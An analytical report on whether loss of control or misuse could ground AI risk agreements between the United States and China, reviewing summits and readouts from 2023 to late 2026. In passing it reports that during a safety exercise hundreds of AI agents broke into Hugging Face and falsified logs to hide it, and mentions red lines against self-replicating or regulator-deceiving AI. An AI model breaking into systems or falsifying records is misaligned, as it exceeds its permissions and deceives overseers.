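# Loss of control and misuse as bases for AI risk agreements between the United States and China

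## What does it take for a risk to support an agreement between rivals?

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and both governments say it carries serious dangers. They have discussed these dangers on and off since 2023, and in September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a direct line for warning each other of AI emergencies. They are also competing to lead in AI. Washington restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent regards the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported in November 2026. Both governments expect this competition to continue, so whether an agreement on AI risk would hold depends a good deal on which risk they give as the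 reason for it.

A risk is an *anchor* when both governments accept it as the stated reason for an agreement and it keeps the agreement going after relations worsen. Mentioning a risk in a joint text is not nearly enough. At a British summit in 2023, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged possible catastrophic harm from the misuse of AI and from loss of control over it. But China did not join the intergovernmental statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024 (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

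### Four terms

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting outside the control of the people responsible for them. The term can cover anything from a single agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) exceeding its permissions to systems that nobody can stop, and researchers disagree about how much of that range it should include. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, treats it as a matter of degree, so even a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails technically counts. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found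 none.

The wide definition of loss of control is more useful for diplomacy because it covers events that have already happened. In July 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. The narrow definition excludes this incident because people could still contain the agents. Two governments that adopted the narrow definition would have nothing to warn each other about until people had already lost control.

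*Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues include many kinds of harm, from scams and blackmail to influence campaigns, but cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons matter most between governments. For example, a person with little training might ask a chatbot how to produce a dangerous pathogen and get a usable answer. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out help of that kind. The person in this example is a *non-state actor*, meaning a criminal, a terrorist or another person or group that does not act for a government. State-linked groups also use AI in cyber operations, and a government views a promise against misuse very differently when the promise would cover its own hackers.

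Loss of control and misuse can overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could also lose control of AI because someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. When a hospital's computers go down, staff cannot tell at first whether a criminal or a runaway AI agent is responsible.

*Political security* is the Chinese government's term for protecting Communist Party rule and the political system. A convincing fake video of a Party leader announcing his resignation would threaten it, even if no network failed and nobody fell ill. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, published by Brookings, a Washington think tank, points to a 2017 plan in which China's State Council promoted AI while seeking to avoid risks to social, economic and political stability. *Content governance* means the rules on what AI systems may generate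 and what may circulate online, such as China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. A rule that companies must label AI-generated images would also be content governance, and both governments have an interest in it. But negotiation is difficult because Beijing may count a chatbot answer attacking the Party as misuse, while Washington may count it as ordinary speech.

### What the choice of risk decides

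"AI" is too broad a subject for a negotiation. In American–Chinese meetings, as Brookings observes, the word has covered everything from self-driving cars and face-swapping apps to a robot apocalypse, and officials will make no progress until they pick particular problems. Their choice affects who attends. Talks about pathogens require public-health officials and people who guard weapons secrets, while talks about runaway agents require the engineers who test models, many of whom work for companies. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the leading figures so far have been Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who usually deal with each other on trade.

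The choice of risk also affects what each government promises. If the concern is terrorists, each government would promise to keep capable models away from them, which would burden developers of *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An agreement about systems escaping their makers' control would instead cover how laboratories test and supervise their most advanced work, and would probably burden whoever is ahead the most. Some subjects would stop the talks altogether, and Brookings names American export controls on chips and Chinese domestic surveillance. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise suggested leaving chips to separate meetings, in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

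### From talks to verified limits

The weakest form of agreement is an agreement to talk. *Track 1* talks take place between governments, while *Track 2* talks bring together scholars, scientists and former officials, who can speak more freely because they commit nobody. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had run a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security for five years by the time their governments opened official talks on AI in 2024. Sun and Zhang (2024, *AI*), of the Tsinghua centre, recommend holding Track 2 meetings before each official round, to find out where the two sides already agree, and afterwards, to go over what the officials discussed.

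A shared vocabulary requires a little more from the two sides. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams started a glossary with six terms, including autonomy and lethality, and placed each government's published wording side by side without trying to merge the definitions. That was probably wise, because the two governments have not yet agreed on what to call the technology itself. Trump says "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it.

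The third is an *incident channel*, an agreed line through which one government warns the other of a serious AI event. It commits both sides to pass on news but doesn't otherwise restrict what they do. In a *stated principle*, each government declares what it will or will not do. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had issued the same sentence in 1985. Principles are easy to agree on because nobody checks compliance and each side can describe them in its own way. Bessent described an understanding from Shenzhen that humans would take part in military decisions involving AI. In the account from China's Xinhua news agency, Xi called more generally for AI to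 remain under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints the two accounts together.

With *matching domestic safeguards*, each government imposes similar rules on its own companies, such as a duty to test models before release. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) call this kind of parallel effort "coordination" and reserve "collaboration" for joint work. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Such an exchange may lead to matching rules, but it obliges neither side to adopt any. The top level is *verified limits*, which are caps or bans that each party can check the other is keeping. Proposals to slow AI development by treaty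 belong at this level, and the United States and China have no such agreement on AI.

This order reflects how tightly each form binds a government, not how much work it takes. A principle needs only one sentence, while an incident channel needs technical staff, an agreed threshold for raising the alarm and, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, domestic rules that make companies report to their own government first. A risk may well support the weaker forms but not the stronger ones. Two governments can talk about nearly anything that alarms them both, but to limit what laboratories may build, they must open those laboratories to some kind of check and give up whatever they would have built.

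### Five tests

People who study AI diplomacy often look to earlier agreements on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reviews such agreements. The Cold War record suggests five tests for whether a risk could support an agreement between two rivals.

1. Both governments think the harm serious.
2. The harm falls on both, and it is not a weapon of one against the other.
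3. The two sides can discuss it without handing over capability.
4. Each side can check the other's promises.
5. The remedy does not cost one side much more than the other.

The risk of unintended nuclear detonations easily passed the first two tests. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing them during an arms race. Both governments feared such an accident, and neither could use one against the other, because it might have started a war that neither had chosen. The first test is harder to judge for AI than it looks, because governments mention risks freely. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. Such wide overlap is weak evidence of which harms either government would make sacrifices to avoid.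 The restrictions a government puts on its own companies are better evidence.

The same nuclear cooperation illustrates the third test. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it could do so because both countries gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, says only that Washington offered to share them, and warns that an exchange of AI safety ideas could turn out one-sided. Sharing is harder with AI because some methods for making a model safer also make it more capable. The usual example is training a model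 on people's ratings of its answers. Testing whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons also involves secrets that no government wants to show a rival.

Washington didn't need to check whether Moscow fitted the locks, because it gained from each one fitted and lost little if Moscow fitted none. Limits on weapons are different, since a side that keeps its promise is worse off if the other cheats. The fourth test is therefore whether each side can check that the other is complying. This need also led to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured an underground nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. A good check also shows the inspector as little as possible beyond what the agreement covers. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Open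 Skies Treaty, signed just after the Cold War, let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country being overflown could first inspect the aircraft to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors.

The best illustration of the fifth test is a bargain over a third country. Between 1964 and 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding on nuclear sharing within NATO that kept the status quo in Europe and denied West Germany a bomb of its own. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, credits this understanding with opening the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Much of the burden fell on West Germany, which was not a party to the deal. Agreements aimed at terrorists and criminals have a similar appeal, but it weakens because American or Chinese companies would have to change what they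 release.

A risk can fail any one of these tests and still support an agreement. The missile treaties of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with weapons that the two sides had pointed at each other, which clearly fails the second test. But satellites let each government count the other's launchers, and the limits were close enough to equal that both could accept them. A risk that does badly on one test has to do better on the rest. Weaker forms of agreement also require a risk to pass fewer tests. Talks require little beyond the first, an incident channel depends heavily on the second and third, and verified limits require the fourth and fifth.

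### The positions in the debate

People who argue about American–Chinese agreements on AI disagree largely over which of these tests is decisive. Some would put misuse first because it involves an enemy outside both governments. Bessent told CNBC in May 2026 that a protocol between the two countries should keep powerful models from non-state actors, and Brookings had earlier recommended talks on "mutual vulnerability" to attacks on hospitals and power grids and to the release of pathogens. Others would put loss of control first because no government can aim a system it does not control. The best-known statement of this view comes from scientists from both countries in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series whose Beijing statement drew red lines at AI systems that replicate on their own or deceive regulators. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*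 (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) found experts in both countries who feared AI escaping human control, though experts' statements do not reliably predict what their governments will sign. A third group expects neither risk to support much of an agreement while the rivalry lasts. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the modest results of the September 2026 summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Trump said at that summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the lead, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Officials do not always hold to one view. By late September Bessent was naming both uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible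 subjects for the talks, as Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported.

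## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. American officials say the two governments also reached an understanding about military decisions, but neither government has released a text. None of this limits what an American or Chinese company may build.

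Most of what outsiders know about these agreements comes from *readouts*, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. A phrase that appears in both readouts was probably negotiated, while one that appears in only one may be something that side said during the meeting or something it wishes the other had accepted.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Both governments' readouts recorded the plan, and the American one referred to the risks of advanced AI systems without specifying any. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister also seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals. The two governments agreed to create such a channel for AI incidents almost three years later.

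The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024, and they went badly. The Americans sent a large delegation and had high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the reaction by saying that Chinese officials assume an American proposal to limit any capability is a trap. The newspaper does not identify the four attendees, and the officials it quotes by name are all American, so a Chinese participant might well describe the talks differently.

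The two governments issued separate readouts. Washington said its delegation had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. So the Americans had raised both risks in Geneva, but the misuse they complained of was partly the other government's. That is much harder to discuss than misuse by terrorists, because one of the two parties would have to admit to being the problem. Geneva is also not a clean test of whether loss of control can support an agreement, because the Chinese delegation would probably have brought up chips whatever risk the Americans had led with.

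Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their readouts in nearly the same words, which makes it the clearest statement on a specific AI risk that the two have made together. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed they could agree on something about AI at all.

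The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though people often describe it more broadly. The Los Angeles Times, for example, calls it an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which also includes the sensors and software that warn of an attack, the analysis used to explain the warning to a leader, and the communications that carry an order. A president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have kept to the statement. Neither government had said that it wanted to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the promise did not require either to give up a plan.

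Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, has proposed extending the statement to other nuclear powers and specifying what human control requires in practice. The second would probably be harder. Officials would have to decide, for example, whether human control rules out software that recommends targets, or how much time a person must have to question a machine's warning. These questions involve how each country's forces work, which neither military likes to discuss with the other. But without some answers, each side can only guess what the other thinks it has promised.

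Nobody took up this work in the months after Lima. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested, because the new administration favoured a far more hands-off approach to AI. The change of government was enough to stop the talks until the spring of 2026, even though the two countries had had no crisis over AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

The talks revived because of Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm about the model in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted such a channel but had not settled its form. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic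 and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was sceptical, saying that American policymakers offered almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI.

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists results as specific as 200 Boeing aircraft and the renewed export licences of more than 400 beef facilities, but does not mention AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* points out that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology.

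The news about AI came from outside these documents. Bessent told CNBC that month about a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A few days after the summit, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology. Mehta's scepticism was therefore out of date within about a week, at least about an agreement to talk. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the summit with helping to make the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

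This was the closest the two governments had come to citing misuse by non-state actors as their reason for working together. But the evidence is an American interview and a newspaper's description of what both sides feared, and no text of Bessent's protocol has been published.

The two sides' announcements often differ, and the differences don't always mean much. After the same summit, China had not confirmed the White House's claim that it would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year. Gabriel Wildau, a China analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, regarded the differences over agriculture, tariffs and rare earths as minor, according to Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The White House's omission of AI is harder to dismiss. The two governments agreed that they had made a deal on farm trade, and each published its own version of it, but the White House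 published nothing on AI that Beijing could confirm or dispute.

### New York, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, and that export controls on chips were not on the agenda. The subject of chips had taken over the Geneva talks.

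The meeting produced no joint text. Bessent said that the officials had picked up where they "left off in Beijing" (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). Xinhua called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, and placed them within the two countries' consultations on trade and the economy (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The Taiwanese news site United Daily News later counted this meeting as the first round of the new AI dialogue, with He and Bessent as chairs (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). That would explain why both governments spoke of the dialogue's "next" meeting when they announced it a few days after the meeting.

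The advantage of holding AI talks inside trade talks is that Bessent and He Lifeng meet regularly and can take a proposal directly to their presidents, which a specialised working group often cannot. The disadvantage is that a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks too, or one side could start to treat a promise on AI as something to exchange for soybean purchases. A shared risk can do little to sustain an agreement that depends on how the trade talks are going.

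### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit from 23 to 25 September produced the most substantial agreement on AI between the two countries so far. Each government published its own text. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also described a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The order and wording are so close that officials must have worked from common language.

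The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", while Xinhua wrote "artificial intelligence" throughout. A smaller difference is that the next meeting was promised *by* November in the American text and *in* November in the Chinese text.

Both texts refer only to "risks" and "incidents", without naming specific dangers such as runaway agents, hackers or pathogens. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. This vagueness may have made the agreement possible, because the Americans could think of the Hugging Face break-in and the Chinese of an American model attacking Chinese banks, without anyone having to decide whether either was mainly a problem of control or of misuse. It will make things harder later, when officials have to decide how serious an incident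 must be before they raise the alarm.

Chinese officials have said more about the purpose of the talks than about the dangers of AI. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called dialogue with Washington an important way to make AI development benefit people everywhere, and part of building a stable relationship with the United States. He also stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

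At the same summit the two sides agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The military talks have since moved faster than the AI talks. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a group on unsafe encounters between ships and aircraft met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Beijing disclosed that the militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which disagreements inside the American administration have slowed. The reported subjects of these meetings have been ships, aircraft and crisis lines, though the meetings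 would also be a natural place to work out rules for military AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, besides the exchange on pre-release testing, he expected the two sides to share practices for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ on AI.

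China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. According to the summary broadcast by the Hong Kong channel Phoenix, in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (凤凰网, 2026), Xie called for more cooperation on trade, technology and cultural exchange and for careful handling of differences. The plans for an alert channel and shared testing methods came from Bessent, so they are good evidence of what Washington wanted from the Shenzhen meeting, but not of what Beijing had accepted.

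Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent described an understanding on military decisions to CNBC. According to VOA, it was not in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's wording varied during the interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement.

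These are quite different promises. The first would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to follow, while the last would permit a great deal of automation once a commander had approved the operation as a whole. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the same question of whether a human would have to confirm every strike or only authorise the campaign. A week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

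In the Chinese account, which Rediff quotes from Xinhua, Xi asked for joint work to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz reports that the foreign ministry's readout uses similar language and mentions no limits on military systems. The Chinese account is compatible with a rule about military operations, since a commander who hands a war over to software has also given up human control in Xi's sense. But Xi was proposing what the two countries should do, and his words could apply equally to a power grid or a chatbot. They don't confirm that he accepted such a rule.

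Trump's own remarks add little, because he named no rule. According to *Bessent*, Frudd's (2026) report for The Epoch Times, he said after returning to Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulations for safety. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

This subject is more demanding than the one in Lima because both militaries are building the systems in question. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents can. He supports keeping humans involved, but worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced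 an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, less than two months before the Shenzhen meeting. A real limit on automated warfare would require both governments to give up capabilities they are funding, which may be one reason nothing is in writing.

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' summary of it lists reform of the United Nations, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts, but not AI. If the three had wanted to extend the Lima sentence to Russia, as Sun's proposal would suggest, a statement on nuclear risk was an obvious place to do it.

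### The November round and the December summit

After Shenzhen, the next scheduled event was the formal round of the dialogue that both governments had promised for November. 聯合新聞網 reported that they had confirmed 27 November as the date and were preparing the agenda and the list of participants through the trade consultations. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, a topic close to the exchange on testing that Bessent expected.

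It is unclear whether the meeting took place. The date comes from a single news report published beforehand, and neither the round nor who attended has been confirmed. Most likely, officials met quietly, counted the discussions in Shenzhen as the round, or delayed the meeting. Until one government publishes an account, the September meeting in New York is the last round that can be treated as having happened.

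Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, when the United States hosts the summit of the G20 group of large economies. Neither government appears to have announced plans for AI at the summit. A joint text on the Shenzhen understanding, or a named contact on each side for the incident channel, would be a modest step and would show that the two governments had begun to put the autumn's agreements into practice.

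### The record so far

| Date and place | Risk named | Form | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Risks of advanced AI in general | Agreement to talk | Separate readouts, both recording the planned talks |
| May 2024, Geneva | Runaway AI and misuse, including by China (American side) | Track 1 talks | Separate readouts with different complaints |
| November 2024, Lima | A machine deciding to use nuclear weapons | Stated principle | Nearly the same sentence in both readouts |
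| May 2026, Beijing | Misuse by non-state actors (Bessent and press reports) | Agreement to talk | Nothing on AI in the White House fact sheet; Beijing confirmed the dialogue afterwards |
| 20 September 2026, New York | AI incidents, unspecified | Track 1 talks; American proposal for a channel | Separate accounts |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | "Risks" and "incidents", unspecified | Regular dialogue and incident channel | Separate texts, closely matched except for the name of the technology |
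| 10 November 2026, New York | Shared risks and misunderstandings | Bessent's plans for the dialogue | American speech only |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | AI acting alone in major military operations (Bessent); AI escaping human control (Xi) | Spoken understanding | No joint text; each side's own account |
| 27 November 2026, place not announced | Not known | Planned round of the dialogue | None confirmed |

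The two governments' texts match when they name no particular danger, as in Washington, or a danger that neither government was tempted to create, as in Lima. No text that both have published about their bilateral dealings gives misuse by non-state actors or loss of control over AI systems as the reason for an agreement. The Bletchley Declaration named both kinds of risk, but dozens of other countries also signed it, and it created no obligations between the United States and China.

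Officials have been more specific in their spoken remarks, but they have not focused on a single risk. In Geneva, the Americans raised runaway AI and the Chinese dismissed it. In May 2026, the emphasis was on misuse by terrorists and criminals. By November, Xi was calling for human control of AI in general, while Bessent was describing a rule for armies. The Chinese government's public language seems to have shifted towards concern about loss of control, although nearly any government could endorse the phrase "human control".

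There is also some evidence that the new talks are sturdier than the Geneva ones. On 16 November the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, The Straits Times reported. Xi still met Trump three days later and discussed AI with him. In 2024, by contrast, a dispute over chips took over the conversation. But an agreement to talk and to pass on warnings requires so little of either government that it has not yet been tested much.

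## What does each government fear most?

The American government's greatest fear about AI is that China will overtake the United States. The Chinese government most fears that hostile foreigners, above all Americans, will use AI to weaken Communist Party rule and hold China back. Both governments are less afraid of loss of control and misuse by terrorists, though these fears became more prominent during 2026.

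### Why Washington wants to stay ahead

Washington takes the Chinese challenge seriously enough to limit its own companies' sales. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the most advanced American AI chips and the machines for making them. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips running together for weeks or months, and Chinese manufacturers cannot yet match them. The rules have cost Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips, a good deal of business in a very large market.

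Washington has not always been willing to restrict chip sales to China fully. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The restrictions of November 2026 were tighter and extended to rented chips. A Chinese company can send its data to a foreign data centre, train its model on rented chips there and download the finished model. No chip enters China, so a ban on shipments alone does little to stop this.

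American officials care so much about the lead partly because they think it could become permanent. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to use their best models to train the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Many researchers believe that the first company to master it could pull so far ahead that nobody would catch up. Trump made the same point that week in a post that said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

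But many people at these companies also fear recursive self-improvement more than anything else, because a system that keeps improving itself may end up beyond human control. Washington therefore has a reason to slow down, even though its fear of losing the race pushes it to go faster. Sarah Heck, who leads public policy at Anthropic, tried to reconcile these fears at a forum that month, arguing that "you cannot do safety from second place". She has a point, because a country that has fallen behind can do little to influence how the leader builds its systems. But a Chinese official could use the same argument to justify catching up, and if both governments believe it, neither will want to slow down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in America's lead.

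Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to keep the chip restrictions. He argued in an open letter in September that democracies should maintain their advantage over China, according to a New York Times report by Lily Kuo that Infobae published in Spanish. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would only make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. The Global Times, a Party tabloid, called Amodei's plan an unrealistic delusion.

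The American fear of falling behind can't easily lead to an agreement, because the remedy is for China to remain weaker. That puts the whole burden on China and so fails the fifth test completely. Export controls matter to the negotiations mainly because they affect how China sees everything else Washington proposes, as they did in Geneva.

### The dispute over copied models

American officials also accuse Chinese companies of getting around the controls by copying American models. The usual method is *distillation*, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The copy is inexact, but distillation costs much less than the original research and needs fewer of the chips that Washington is trying to withhold. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation.

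Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. American officials say they have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models, the Los Angeles Times reported. The newspaper gave no details of that evidence, so it is hard to judge how much of Chinese laboratories' progress comes from copying.

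In September 2026, Anthropic made the more specific accusation that Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, had been redirecting its users' questions to Claude, Anthropic's model. According to Infobae, the redirected material included video surveillance linked to the Chinese military and proprietary information from well-known Chinese technology companies. A company that kept Claude's answers could use them for distillation, though redirecting questions is not distillation in itself.

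If Anthropic is right, both governments have reason to be angry with Moonshot. Washington would object that an American model was serving Chinese customers, some of them apparently military, without its maker's consent, and Beijing would object that confidential Chinese data was reaching an American company's computers. They might agree that the practice should stop, but for entirely different reasons, and Washington would be asking Beijing to police Chinese companies for the benefit of American ones.

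Copying also makes misuse more likely. A distilled model can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards. If the developer then releases its weights, criminals in China can use it too, so Beijing could share this American complaint.

### The alarm of spring 2026 and the split in the administration

Trump's second administration had shown little interest in AI talks with Beijing until Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Officials who believed in America's lead probably wanted to discuss an American model with China because a lead gives little protection against misuse. If an American company can build such a model, a Chinese one may do so later and publish it, and a criminal group could then use it against hospitals in either country. Bessent's protocol on non-state actors fits this explanation.

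The alarm also changed American domestic policy. Over the summer, parts of the administration that had opposed regulation came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times, which noted that China already had a similar process. Because the framework applies to American companies, it is some evidence of real concern. The export controls are stronger evidence, since the framework is loose and the government has been enforcing the controls for years.

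The administration has not settled on a view, however. In the week before Xi's visit, its members still disagreed about whether to negotiate with China at all, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement. Meanwhile, Bessent was preparing proposals for his Chinese counterpart. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only protection needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and accused Beijing of stirring up American opposition to the data centres.

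Chinese officials often make accusations like that last one, blaming foreigners for discontent at home. Trump was complaining about foreign influence on public opinion, which Beijing would call an information security issue. But he has not proposed rules on it, and nothing suggests that his officials want it on the agenda.

Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that a round of the dialogue before the summit now looked "entirely unlikely", but Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York a few days later. Kennedy also suggested that having few or no guardrails probably suited both presidents "just fine". That has held up better, because the summit produced only a dialogue and an incident channel, which don't restrict either government's own programme.

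Trump's statement in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" is compatible with a telephone line between the two capitals, which needs no international body and which either president can drop when he likes. The statement would be much harder to reconcile with inspectors or a treaty organisation, because Trump objects to an outside authority however well it works. The officials who doubt verification have a separate objection, which a good enough method of checking could in principle answer.

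### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026, eleven days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, he published an article on AI and national security in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine managed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called the article one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses AI's dangers.

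In Cowhig's English version, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen opened by calling AI a strategic technology and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He wrote that China should treat innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline, and he did not argue for a slower pace. He then discussed six risks, which the financial site JRJ printed at length in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

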